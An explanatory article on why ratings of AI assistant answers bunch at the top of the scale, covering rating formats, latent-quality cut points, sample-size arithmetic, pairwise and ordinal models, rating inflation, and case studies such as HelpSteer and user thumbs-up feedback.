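# Ceiling effects and scale compression in ratings of AI responses

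## What does it mean for ratings of AI responses to hit a ceiling?

A ceiling effect occurs when so many answers receive the top score that the ratings no longer show real differences among them. A good answer and an excellent one, for example, get the same score. Companies that build AI assistants collect ratings from paid annotators, who follow written instructions, and from ordinary users, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. The companies use these ratings to compare language models (AI systems that write text in response to a typed request, or prompt), monitor products already in use, and train new models.

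Ceiling effects were known long before AI. If most of a class gets full marks on an exam, the exam cannot identify the best student, and if most patients report perfect function on a health questionnaire, it cannot show that some of them are still improving. With AI answers, the problem tends to grow as models improve, because raters use the same five-star scale for better answers.

### One prompt, two answers, six formats

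Suppose a user asks how to work out a 15% tip on a $48 bill in their head. Answer A is to take a tenth of the bill, $4.80, and add half of that again, $2.40, which makes $7.20. Answer B is to multiply 48 by 0.15, which also makes $7.20. Both are correct and clear. But A is plainly better, because the user asked for mental arithmetic and B leaves the hard part to them. One imaginary rater, who has no complaint about either answer, might judge them like this:

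| Format | Verdict | What the record keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | A up, B up | Both answers are acceptable | Any difference between them |
| Five stars | A 5, B 5 | Both answers are at the top | That A is better |
| Labelled Likert scale | A 5, B 4 | The level of each answer, and their order | How much better A is |
| Pairwise comparison | A | The order | The size of the gap, and whether either answer is any good |
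| Graded preference | A is better (not "slightly", not "much") | The order and a rough size | Whether either answer is any good |
| Forced choice | A | The order | The size of the gap, the level, and any view that the two are equal |

Thumbs, stars and Likert scales are absolute ratings, in which the rater scores each answer by itself. Thumbs allow only two ratings, and A and B get the same one. Stars allow more, but the rater has no guidance on how four stars differ from five, and someone with no complaint has little reason to take one off. A Likert scale is an ordered set of labelled categories, usually five or seven, and the labels can help. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human judgements, gives an example in which a 4 is for an answer that is correct, clear and useful, and a 5 is for one that is also notably helpful.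 That wording gives the rater a reason to score A and B differently, but a rater who finds both notably helpful will still give two fives. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of the same kind of training, notes that answers of similar quality are generally hard to tell apart when each one gets its feedback alone.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Many interfaces also let the rater choose a tie. One is Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. A vote shows which answer the rater prefers, but not how good that answer is. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative.

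A graded preference also records how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Lambert's five-point version runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". He and others also call this a Likert scale, the same name used for the scale that grades one answer at a time, so the two are easy to confuse. Forced choice removes the tie option. This matters when the two answers are close, but not for the tip question, where nobody would have chosen a tie.

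A rating format can also record how strongly annotators prefer an answer while forcing them to choose one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators three strengths of preference in each direction and no option for "equally good". A seventh option covered pairs in which both answers were too bad for a winner to matter. They wanted to discourage neutral ratings and make annotators look harder at small differences. However, a forced choice between two equally good answers is recorded in the same way as a slight preference.

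### Latent quality and cut points

The imaginary rater gave A and B five stars each and then picked A without hesitation. These judgments are consistent, and statisticians have a standard way to describe them. They suppose that the rater first perceives the quality of an answer as a point on a continuous line. This is called latent quality because nobody else can observe it. The rater then converts this point into one of the available categories. A cut point is the level of latent quality at which the rater moves from one category to the next.

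*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) explains the scheme for researchers who study how people use computers. A scale with K categories needs K − 1 cut points, so a five-star scale needs four and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating needs one. An answer gets two stars if its quality lies above the first cut point and no higher than the second, three if it lies between the second and the third, and so on. Answers A and B differ in quality, but both lie above this rater's last cut point, so both get five stars.

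The cut points leave a trace in the proportions of the ratings. Syiem and Velloso assume that latent quality follows a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with its average at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of ratings are 1s, the first cut point must lie where 10% of the curve is below it, at −1.28. If another 15% are 2s, the second lies at the 25% mark, or −0.67. (In real analyses the software estimates the cut points jointly with everything else in the model, but the intuition holds.)

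The same reasoning applies when raters are generous. If 70% of all ratings are five stars, only 30% of the curve lies below the last cut point, which puts that point at about −0.52, roughly half a standard deviation below the average answer. Every answer from slightly weak to the best then gets five stars.

Every rating category includes answers of differing quality. Wang and colleagues note that two answers can both earn a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable. An answer rated 3 can earn a 4 if it improves enough, but the top category has no upper limit, so an answer rated 5 keeps that rating however much it improves.

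The cut points also don't have to be evenly spaced. Syiem and Velloso describe people who move easily from 3 to 4 but keep the 5 for something exceptional, so the step from 4 to 5 covers a much longer stretch of the line than the step from 3 to 4. A rater with the opposite habit starts from 5 and takes stars off for faults. Because both raters use the numbers 1 to 5, their ratings look interchangeable even though the same number can mean different things.

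### Ceiling effect, scale compression and true equality

People use "the scale is saturated" loosely for several different situations, and the remedy depends on which one they are in.

A ceiling effect occurs when most answers lie above the last cut point. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* identifies two features in the dictionary definitions: scores bunch near the maximum, and the measure becomes insensitive to changes in the latent variable. The insensitivity is the harmful feature, because if B improved until it was as good as A, its rating would still be five stars.

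Scale compression means that equal differences in quality produce smaller differences in score in one part of the scale than in another. *Validation of the Persian Translation of the Children’s Test Anxiety Scale* includes a table that converts raw questionnaire totals into logits, a unit that represents the same difference in anxiety at every level. In the middle of the range, going from 13 to 14 points corresponds to 0.25 logits. Near the top, going from 24 to 25 corresponds to 0.81, so a child there needs more than three times the increase in anxiety to gain one point. These are totals over several questions and have nothing to do with AI, but a bounded scale for rating AI responses can be compressed in the same way. *To be objective in Experimental Phenomenology* compares raw scores of this kind to a distorting mirror, in which the head is still above the chest and the chest above the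 legs, but the proportions are wrong.

A tie at the top of the scale is not a problem when the answers are equally good. Suppose a third answer, C, explains the same trick as A in slightly different words. A and C both get five stars, as they should, and no information is lost because they don't differ in quality.

Compression preserves the order of the answers, so an analyst with a good model of the cut points can approximately recover the scale's true shape. But when ratings hit a ceiling, the order at the top is lost, and no later analysis of the same scores can show which of two answers rated five was better. Two fives may mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is better but the scale has no higher score for it. Only evidence from outside the scores can distinguish these cases.

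The usual warning sign of a ceiling effect is the top-box share, the proportion of ratings in the highest category, but it can't always establish one. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* applies the customary threshold in health research, under which a ceiling effect is present if more than 15% of patients report the highest possible score. Many sets of star ratings of AI answers could easily exceed that threshold. But the rule assumes that patients with the top score still differ from one another. That assumption is reasonable for hand function, but much less obviously true of the quality of AI answers to an easy question.

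Two answers can also be equally good without the models that wrote them being equally capable. For example, a weak model and a strong one can both name Canberra as the capital of Australia. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about the ties that visitors to Arena record, since a tie may reflect an easy prompt more than two well-matched models.

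### Order, level and size

How much a ceiling matters depends on what somebody wants the ratings for.

A developer who wants to know which of two models gives better answers will find the ratings close to useless if both models get mostly five stars. Compression can also distort the comparison, because people usually compare averages. Suppose one model gets two 4s and another gets a 3 and a 5, so both average 4. If the step from 4 to 5 covers twice as much quality as the step from 3 to 4, the second model is better on average, but the scores hide this. Syiem and Velloso warn that analyses that treat such categories as evenly spaced can even put two groups in the wrong order.

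Monitoring a product requires a measure of absolute quality, to show whether this month's answers are good enough and whether they are worse than last month's. Pairwise votes are poorly suited to this because they record only that one answer beat another. Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings can work, and a ceiling is less of a problem for them than one might expect. If quality falls far enough, answers drop below the threshold for a thumbs up, and the share of thumbs up falls. But the team cannot see improvement, or a decline that stays within the top category.

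A reward model is trained on human judgements to give any answer a score. Training one requires information about how much better one answer is than another. Developers use the model's scores to train an AI system to produce higher-scoring answers, and the scores determine how strongly that training favours one answer over another.

Wang and colleagues describe two common ways to build one. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating itself, often on a five-point scale, so two fives in the data become two identical targets. The alternative learns from pairs, and it relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a strength, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. For answers A and B with strengths a and b:

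P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If a is 2 and b is 1, the difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Analysts usually use the formula in reverse. If 73 out of 100 raters chose A, they infer that the two strengths differ by about 1. They can therefore estimate how far apart the two strengths are from votes that each record only which response a rater preferred. Handling ties requires an extended version of the formula.

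Pairwise comparisons don't establish how good an answer is in absolute terms. Strengths of 12 and 11 give the same 73% chance that the first answer is preferred as strengths of 2 and 1, and Lambert notes that adding any constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward model trained this way can learn that A is better than B without any fixed score at which an answer counts as good. Graded preferences could provide more information about the size of the difference, but developers do not always use it. Lambert describes early work in which annotators rated each pair on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced every judgement to a choice between the two answers before training the reward model.

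## Why does a rating scale lose the difference between good and excellent?

A rating scale gives two answers different scores only when a cut point, the level of quality where one score changes to the next, lies between them. As answers improve, more of them pass the last cut point and get the top score, so fewer pairs get different scores.

### The same gap in two places

Suppose the quality that raters perceive in a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Perceived quality varies because a model writes some answers better than others and because raters disagree about the same answer. Every rater uses a five-star scale with cut points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Two middling models have average qualities of 0 and 0.5, and two strong models have 2.5 and 3.0, so the gap within each pair is half a standard deviation.

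A rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each cut point that the answer exceeds. The average rating is therefore 1 plus the chances of exceeding each of the four cut points:

average rating = 1 + Φ(μ + 1.5) + Φ(μ + 0.5) + Φ(μ − 0.5) + Φ(μ − 1.5)

Here μ is the model's average quality, and Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. For the model at 0.5, the four chances are 97.7%, 84.1%, 50% and 15.9%. They add up to 2.48, so its average rating is 3.48. By the same formula, the model at 0 averages 3.00 and the strong models average 4.82 and 4.93. Raising quality by half a standard deviation adds 0.48 stars to the average rating in the middle of the scale and 0.11 stars near the top.

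About 0.09 of that 0.11 comes from the last cut point, between four and five stars. The model at 2.5 has an 84.1% chance of exceeding it, and the model at 3.0 has a 93.3% chance. Nearly every answer from either model exceeds the other three cut points, so for strong models the scale mostly measures whether an answer gets five stars.

If the single cut point for thumbs is at 0.5, the middling models get a thumbs up on 30.9% and 50% of their answers, and the strong models on 97.7% and 99.4%. The position of the cut point matters more here than the number of categories. If raters gave a thumbs up only to answers above 1.5, the strong models would get one on 84.1% and 93.3% of their answers, and thumbs would separate them about as well as stars do.

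### What the loss costs

A difference of 0.11 stars is still a difference, and a team with enough ratings can detect it. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, which means that a study will detect a real difference four times out of five. They combine this with a 5% two-sided test, which raises a false alarm one time in 20 when no difference exists. The number of ratings needed for each model is then approximately:

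n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The gap between the two average ratings is d, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the individual ratings. For the middling pair, d is 0.477 and the standard deviations are 1.009 and 0.987, so each model needs about 69 ratings. For the strong pair, d is 0.1095 and the standard deviations are 0.448 and 0.285, so each model needs about 184.

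The study needs 2.7 times as many ratings at the top of the scale. The gap there is 4.4 times smaller, which alone would require 19 times as many ratings, but ratings near the ceiling also vary much less because most of them are fives.

In a pairwise comparison, by contrast, the rater's choice depends on the gap between the answers, not on their level. If each answer's perceived quality varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The better model wins with probability Φ(0.5/1.41), which is 63.8% for both pairs. A study needs about 100 comparisons to distinguish 63.8% from a coin toss with the same power and test.

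| | Middling pair (0 and 0.5) | Strong pair (2.5 and 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average stars | 3.00 and 3.48 | 4.82 and 4.93 |
| Share of fives | 6.7% and 15.9% | 84.1% and 93.3% |
| Star ratings needed per model | 69 | 184 |
| Thumbs up, with the cut point at 0.5 | 30.9% and 50.0% | 97.7% and 99.4% |
| Thumbs needed per model | 99 | 815 |
| Comparisons won by the better model | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons needed in total | 100 | 100 |

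Thumbs up/down ratings are the worst at separating good from excellent. With 815 votes on each strong model, the comparison between them depends entirely on roughly 19 thumbs down for one and 5 for the other.

Each comparison requires the rater to read two answers, so 100 comparisons take 200 readings. Star ratings take 138 readings for the middling pair and 368 for the strong pair. A team that wants to minimize reading would therefore do better with star ratings in the middle of the scale and comparisons near the top.

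All these figures assume that prompts don't differ in difficulty and that the noise in each judgement is independent. Real prompts do differ, and if each model answers a different set, those differences add noise to the star ratings. A comparison avoids this because both answers respond to the same prompt. If one rater supplies 50 of the ratings, their habits affect all 50, and the study needs more ratings than the formula gives.

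The example also assumes that raters see differences between excellent answers as clearly as differences between mediocre ones. A layperson who reads two excellent answers to a question about tax law may not, and then the comparison loses much of its advantage. Real ratings sometimes fail to separate models. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) evaluated language models for online counselling, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o each earned "Good" on 73% of ratings.

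### When more ratings help and when they cannot

One of the strong models gets fewer than five stars 15.9% of the time, and the other 6.7%. Those lower ratings carry nearly all the information about the difference between the models. Comparing only the shares of fives would take about 182 ratings per model, practically the same as comparing the averages. As long as some ratings fall below five stars, collecting more ratings makes the two shares more precise, so the ceiling mostly adds expense.

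However, the number of ratings needed rises steeply when both models are better. If the pair is at 4.5 and 5.0, with the same gap as before, only 0.13% and 0.02% of their ratings fall below five stars, and the study needs around 10,000 ratings per model. It still needs about 100 comparisons.

When every rating is a five, the ratings set only a lower limit on a model's quality. If all 100 of a model's ratings are fives, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of its ratings would fall below five. On this invented scale, that puts the model's average quality at about 3.4 or higher. Another model with 100 fives gets the same lower limit, so the analyst can't rank the two from their scores. More fives would raise the limit equally for both.

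Noise can help star ratings separate strong models. A strong model gets four stars only when its answer is unusually weak or the rater is unusually harsh. Suppose the models become more consistent and the raters more careful, so that the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.25. The model at 2.5 is now four standard deviations above the last cut point, and only about 3 in 100,000 of its ratings fall below five stars. The better of the two models would then win 92% of comparisons, up from 63.8%. Training raters to be more consistent can therefore make star ratings less informative at the top, even though it makes comparisons more informative.

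This only works for noise that affects perceived quality before the rater picks a category. A rater who clicks four stars by accident is as likely to do so when rating the better model as when rating the worse one.

### When averages mislead

So far, both models in a pair have had the same spread. If their spreads differ, the averages can mislead even when the sample is enormous. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert", and found that every article that analysed ordered ratings treated the categories as plain numbers. They then showed that this can produce false alarms, missed differences, and inversions, in which the group with the lower latent quality gets the higher average rating.

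A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows that all three errors arise because an average rating depends on both the mean and the spread of latent quality. The cut points from the earlier example can reproduce these errors. Suppose latent quality has a standard deviation of 1 for a steady model and 2 for each of three erratic models, which write both brilliant and poor answers.

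| Model | Average latent quality | Standard deviation | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.5 | 1 | 4.82 |
| Erratic, equally good on average | 2.5 | 2 | 4.44 |
| Erratic, somewhat better | 3.0 | 2 | 4.62 |
| Erratic, much better | 3.9 | 2 | 4.82 |

The steady model scores 0.38 stars higher than an equally good one, which is a false alarm. It also scores higher than a model that is better on average, which is an inversion, and ties with one that is far better, which is a missed difference. In all three cases, the other model's poor answers lower its average rating, and its brilliant answers can't make up for them because they get the same five stars as merely good ones.

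Whether the star average is wrong here depends on what the team wants to know. A hospital that uses a chatbot to answer patients might reasonably prefer the steady model because it produces fewer bad answers. But the team would be wrong to treat the difference between 4.82 and 4.62 as evidence about average quality. The erratic model is somewhat better and would win about 59% of its pairwise comparisons with the steady one. Star ratings and pairwise votes could therefore rank these models in opposite orders without any rater making a mistake.

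Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging over several questions does not solve the problem, and they add that no analysis that treats the scores as plain numbers can reliably detect it. They recommend an ordered-probit model, which uses a bell curve and cut points as in these examples. It can estimate the spread separately from the average because the whole pattern of ratings contains information about both. For instance, the somewhat better erratic model would get ones and twos in 4% of its ratings, compared with 0.1% for the steady model. A tutorial by Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explains how to fit such models in R, a free statistics program.

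*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the criticism to AI. Leaderboards routinely treat ordered scores as plain numbers, it argues, and collecting more data cannot fix the resulting inversions. It recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which drops two assumptions of the invented example: that all prompts are equally hard and that all raters are equally strict. For scores that start at 0, the chance of a score k is:

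P(score = k) ∝ exp[ Σ (θ − δ − α − τₘ) ], summing over m from 1 to k

The model's ability is θ, the item's difficulty is δ, the rater's severity is α, and each τ is a cut point between neighbouring scores. Under the formula, the odds of one score against the score just below it are exp(θ − δ − α − τ). If the sum in the brackets is 1, the odds of the higher score are about 2.7 to 1. For a rater one unit stricter, the sum is 0 and the odds are even. A simple average would count the first rater's leniency as ability in the models they judged.

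Some researchers think the danger of averaging is exaggerated. *Development of the SWB-HL*, a study of a well-being questionnaire for older adults with hearing loss, cites work showing that ordinary numerical methods suit five-point ratings unless the distribution is extremely skewed. The study also ran Liddell and Kruschke's code on its 18 questions. The averages from the ordinal and numerical methods correlated strongly (0.92) but could differ in size.

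In the middle of the invented scale, half a standard deviation of quality produced a difference of 0.48 stars, and using plain averages there would do little harm. That reassurance does not extend to ratings with 84% or 93% fives, which fall under the exception for extreme skew. An ordered model can correct the distortion that unequal spreads cause in such ratings, but it cannot restore the order lost at the ceiling.

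### Better answers or lower standards

Ratings can reach the ceiling because the answers have improved beyond what the scale can distinguish, or because raters have lowered their last cut point and now give five stars to anything with nothing wrong with it. In the invented example, a model at 0.5 gets five stars on 15.9% of its answers. That share rises to 84.1% if the model improves to 2.5, or if the model stays the same and raters lower their last cut point from 1.5 to −0.5. Only the distance between quality and the cut points affects the ratings, so an analyst cannot tell from the ratings alone which of the two moved.

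Online marketplaces have faced this question for years. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large one where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces for which they had data. The freelancers might have improved, or the employers might have become easier to please, so the researchers looked for other records of how satisfied the same employers were.

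In an experiment lasting about ten months, the website also asked employers for private feedback and told them that neither freelancers nor other employers would see it. About 15% of employers privately said they would probably or definitely not hire the person again, whereas fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Among those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Private scores also fell while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly, which is hard to explain if employers were becoming more satisfied.

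The written reviews covered the whole history of the site. Filippas and colleagues trained a program to predict star ratings from the text of reviews from a short early period, then applied it to later reviews. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, while the ratings predicted from the text rose only to 4.25. They attribute the rest, 67.7% of the rise, to lower standards. As a simpler check, they compared ratings from reviews that used the same phrase. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

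It is more certain that lower standards contributed to the rise in ratings than how much they contributed. An earlier draft by Filippas and Horton, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards, while the abstract of the 2022 published version says only that "much of" it was inflation. The text method could also underestimate inflation, since written praise can become more generous too. A press release, INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), quotes Filippas as saying that ratings rose and "it's not because people are more satisfied". This is a stronger claim than the 2020 estimate supports, since that estimate leaves about a third of the rise to greater satisfaction.

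Their explanation is that a bad public rating costs the freelancer work, and some of that cost comes back to the employer as complaints, lost cooperation or guilt. In their model, an employer hides a bad experience when:

b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, Δw is the pay the freelancer loses from a bad rating, and c is the fraction of this loss that the employer feels. Once nearly everyone gets five stars, a four looks like a warning, so employers become reluctant to give fours too. The formal model is simpler, with only good and bad feedback. As more employers lie, good feedback means less, so the penalty for bad feedback shrinks and inflation levels off.

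A change on the website allowed them to test the explanation. In March 2015 the site began to publish averages of the private scores, updating them only after five new scores so that freelancers could not work out who had given which. The scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written reviews barely changed. The gap between actual scores and those predicted from the text grew by about 0.13 points on a scale with a maximum of 10, or about 8% of a standard deviation. This effect is small, but the gap continued to widen each month. Since freelancers could not identify and punish a harsh employer, Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to hurt the freelancers. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that freelancers began telling employers how much the private scores now mattered.

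Inflated ratings can still be informative. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model of rating behaviour to data from eBay, where the median seller has 100% positive feedback. They found that after 25 transactions, ratings identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a few low votes carried most of the information. But sorting sellers into types is a coarser task than ranking two sellers of the same type, and choosing between two excellent models is more like the ranking task.

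The marketplace findings show that cut points can move a long way within a few years, but they are weaker evidence that this has happened with AI answers. No freelancer loses work when a user gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs down, and Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when people rate products such as films, where a low rating hurts nobody. Standards for AI could even rise if users come to expect better answers. A team could check whether standards have shifted by mixing some of last year's answers, unlabelled, into this year's rating tasks. If raters give the old answers more fives than they got a year ago, the cut points have fallen, and the new answers may be no better than the old ones.

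## Are the top-rated answers really equally good?

Ratings of AI answers bunch at the top of the scale on some of the questions annotators are asked and hardly at all on others, even when the same annotators score the same answers.

### A ceiling on one attribute

HelpSteer (2023) and HelpSteer2 (2024) are public datasets that NVIDIA built for training reward models. Annotators gave each answer five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The models that wrote the answers are obsolete now, so the scores are history, but they show how differently the attributes can behave. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, compared the two datasets:

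| Attribute | Mean (HelpSteer → HelpSteer2) | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 → 2.87 | 0.98 → 1.27 | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 → 2.96 | 0.99 → 1.27 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 → 3.64 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.50 |

Only coherence moved close to the maximum. If every score is a whole number, the mean and standard deviation are enough to estimate the share of answers that got full marks. An answer that misses full marks loses at least one point, so an average loss of 0.36 points means that at most 36% of HelpSteer2 answers missed them. The standard deviation shows that some answers lost more than one point, which puts the share that missed full marks between 27% and 31%. Between 69% and 73% of answers therefore got full marks for coherence, up from between 39% and 49% in HelpSteer.

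The lower correlation might suggest that coherence had stopped mattering. Wang and colleagues instead attribute it to the distribution of the scores, since most answers were now coherent, and the figures support them. Multiplying the correlation by the ratio of the two standard deviations shows how much helpfulness rose, on average, with each extra point of coherence:

HelpSteer: 0.635 × 0.979 / 0.770 = 0.81

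HelpSteer2: 0.498 × 1.270 / 0.649 = 0.97

A one-point difference in coherence was associated with a slightly larger difference in helpfulness in the newer dataset than in the older one. But coherence explained less of the variation in helpfulness, because fewer answers lacked coherence.

Helpfulness scores spread out over the same period. Ratings can therefore saturate on one attribute but not another, and a team that looks only at an overall score can miss this. But a wide spread doesn't rule out many answers having the top score, because many poor answers can produce a wide spread by themselves. By the same arithmetic, anywhere from 31% to 54% of HelpSteer2 answers could have full marks for helpfulness. The scale clearly separated bad answers from good ones, but the standard deviation can't show whether it separated good answers from excellent ones.

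Wang and colleagues conclude that coherence is no longer a challenge for stronger models. This is plausible, since a fluent paragraph leaves little to improve, but agreement between annotators does not settle whether the answers with full marks for coherence were equally coherent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.79 for helpfulness in the final dataset but only 0.43 for coherence.

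A low kappa is hard to interpret near a ceiling. Suppose two annotators each give full marks to a random 90% of answers and one point less to the rest. They give the same score to 82% of the answers, yet their kappa is 0, because chance alone produces that much agreement. Kappa could be low because the answers barely differ in coherence, or because they differ in ways the annotators don't notice or the scale can't record.

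The models improved between the datasets, but the prompts and answer lengths also changed. One model with 43 billion parameters wrote the HelpSteer answers, mostly to business prompts averaging about 2,500 characters. Several models with up to 340 billion parameters, along with some human writers, wrote the HelpSteer2 answers, mostly to shorter prompts that ChatGPT users had shared. The HelpSteer2 answers were three times as long on average.

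The annotation changed too. One annotator scored each HelpSteer answer, while at least three scored each HelpSteer2 answer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues also had annotators rate two answers to the same prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much higher helpfulness score. That could widen the spread of helpfulness scores even if the answers were the same. NVIDIA and its contractor also discarded about half of all annotations, partly to remove disagreement. The comparison shows that scores for one attribute can saturate while scores for another don't, but not how much of the change came from better models.

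### Who clicks the thumbs

Annotators have to score every answer they receive, but product users can ignore the thumbs up and down buttons, and usually do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of conversations between an AI coding assistant inside Google and a sample of 372 developers who used it regularly. Of about 36,000 turns, about 200 (0.6%) got a thumbs up or down. Nam and colleagues think developers have little reason to interrupt their work to vote.

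Students who received AI comments on their English essays voted somewhat more often. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) reports votes on about 3% of the grammar comments that students viewed, though nearly half of the students never opened the grammar tab. Of the 588 votes, 92% were likes. Three systems wrote the comments, and likes made up 90.0%, 93.1% and 95.2% of their votes.

Those shares are high enough to make the systems hard to tell apart. The worst system got 26 dislikes in 261 votes, and the best got 8 in 168. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20 if the systems were equally good and every vote were independent. But ten heavy users cast a median of 18.5 votes each, so the votes weren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that. The reasons for the dislikes also suggest that students saved them mostly for mistakes. For 20 of the 45 dislikes,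 the reason was that the comment was wrong, and for two it was a complaint about what the comment highlighted. No student wrote that a correct comment could have been more useful. If students save dislikes for mistakes, a like means only that they found none.

The larger problem is that people choose whether to vote. If satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at different rates, the share of thumbs up differs from the share of satisfied users:

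odds of a thumbs up = odds of satisfaction × (voting rate of satisfied users / voting rate of dissatisfied users)

The same replies can look mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on which users vote. Suppose 80% of replies satisfy the user, or odds of 4 to 1. If dissatisfied users are four times as likely to vote, the odds among the votes are 1 to 1, and only 50% are thumbs up. If satisfied users are four times as likely to vote, the odds are 16 to 1, and 94% are thumbs up.

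Feedback that people volunteer can lean negative or positive, because annoyed users may vote to complain or may leave without voting. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of the developers' follow-up messages, and about 7% were negative and 1% positive. They suggest that developers need to write again when an answer is unsatisfactory but not when it is good. The essay votes, by contrast, were heavily positive. The tools and users differ, so we can't tell from these studies which measure is more accurate.

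Collecting more votes doesn't remove this bias. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used the share of thumbs up mainly to see how users rated conversations that might undermine their own judgement. They warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may include too many that went badly. Each vote also applies to a whole conversation, so one poor reply among ten good ones may not affect the vote.

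They also point out that the mix of voters can change over time. As models improve, fewer votes come from basic failures and a larger share comes from other kinds of conversation. A steady share of thumbs up can therefore hide an improvement. Suppose 80% of replies satisfy users, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote. If satisfaction rises to 90% but dissatisfied users become 2.25 times as likely to vote as satisfied ones, the share of thumbs up stays at 80%.

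A comparison between two models is safer if the product assigns users to them at random. If both models' users also decide whether to vote in the same way, the two voting rates affect both models equally, and the model that satisfies more users still gets the higher share of thumbs up. Random assignment doesn't help when both models satisfy nearly everyone.

App-store reviews come from volunteers too, and their ratings are far from the ceiling. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), average ratings range from 3.19 stars for Claude to 3.99 for Microsoft Copilot. These reviewers rated whole apps, so a usage limit or a crash can lower a rating even when the answers are good.

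### Equivalent scores near the bottom

Some researchers test directly whether models have equal ratings. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 volunteers to rate the answers of ten AI systems to 62 questions, which produced 29,140 ratings. The raters compared each answer with a reference answer from experts and scored it from 1, "completely unfaithful", to 5, "completely faithful". Aledhari and colleagues converted the ratings into deviation from the reference:

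deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

A rating of 5 gives a deviation of 0%, and a rating of 1 gives 100%. Claude and Gemini averaged deviations of 47% and 49%. The other eight systems fell between 77.6% and 80.5%, and the study calls this cluster a ceiling. The word is misleading in a discussion of ratings because these eight systems were rated low, averaging about 1.8 to 1.9 out of 5, close to "mostly unfaithful".

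Aledhari and colleagues claim that these eight systems are equivalent, which is a stronger claim than finding no difference between them. A small study can fail to find a difference that exists. In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin in advance and check whether the data rule out any larger gap. Aledhari and colleagues chose a margin of 5 percentage points of deviation, or 0.2 points on the rating scale. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the gap was below +5 and whether it was above −5, and they report that all 28 pairs passed both tests.

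The widest gap is 2.9 percentage points, between Llama and DeepSeek. The study names Welch's t-test, which treats the two systems' results as unrelated samples. Using the study's published confidence intervals, that test gives a range of about −1 to 7 points for the gap, so this pair should fail. However, both systems answered the same 62 questions. Comparing them question by question removes the variation in difficulty and narrows the range to about 2 to 4 points, which passes.

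That narrower range also excludes zero. Llama's average rating was better than DeepSeek's on at least 45 of the 62 questions, which would happen less than one time in a thousand if the two were equally good. The difference is reliable, but the study counts the systems as equivalent because the gap is within a margin that whoever set it considered too small to matter.

Two models whose average ratings fall within an equivalence margin can also differ greatly in quality. On the invented five-star scale from the previous section, a model with an average quality of 2.5 averages 4.82 stars. No model can average more than 5, so every better model is within 0.2 stars of it. With enough ratings, they would all pass a test for equivalence to it with a 0.2-star margin, including a model that beat it in nearly every comparison.

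Compression matters less for the eight systems in the study because averages of 1.8 or 1.9 aren't very close to the floor. On the invented scale, a difference of 0.2 points near those averages corresponds to about a quarter of a standard deviation of quality, compared with about a fifth in the middle of the scale.

The reference answer is a bigger problem. A perfect score means an answer captures everything important in the reference, so an answer that improves on the reference can't score higher than one that matches it. A correct answer that takes a different approach may score much lower. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a large deviation from the reference doesn't necessarily mean low quality. They also note that Arena's votes don't show the large gap between the top two systems and the rest.

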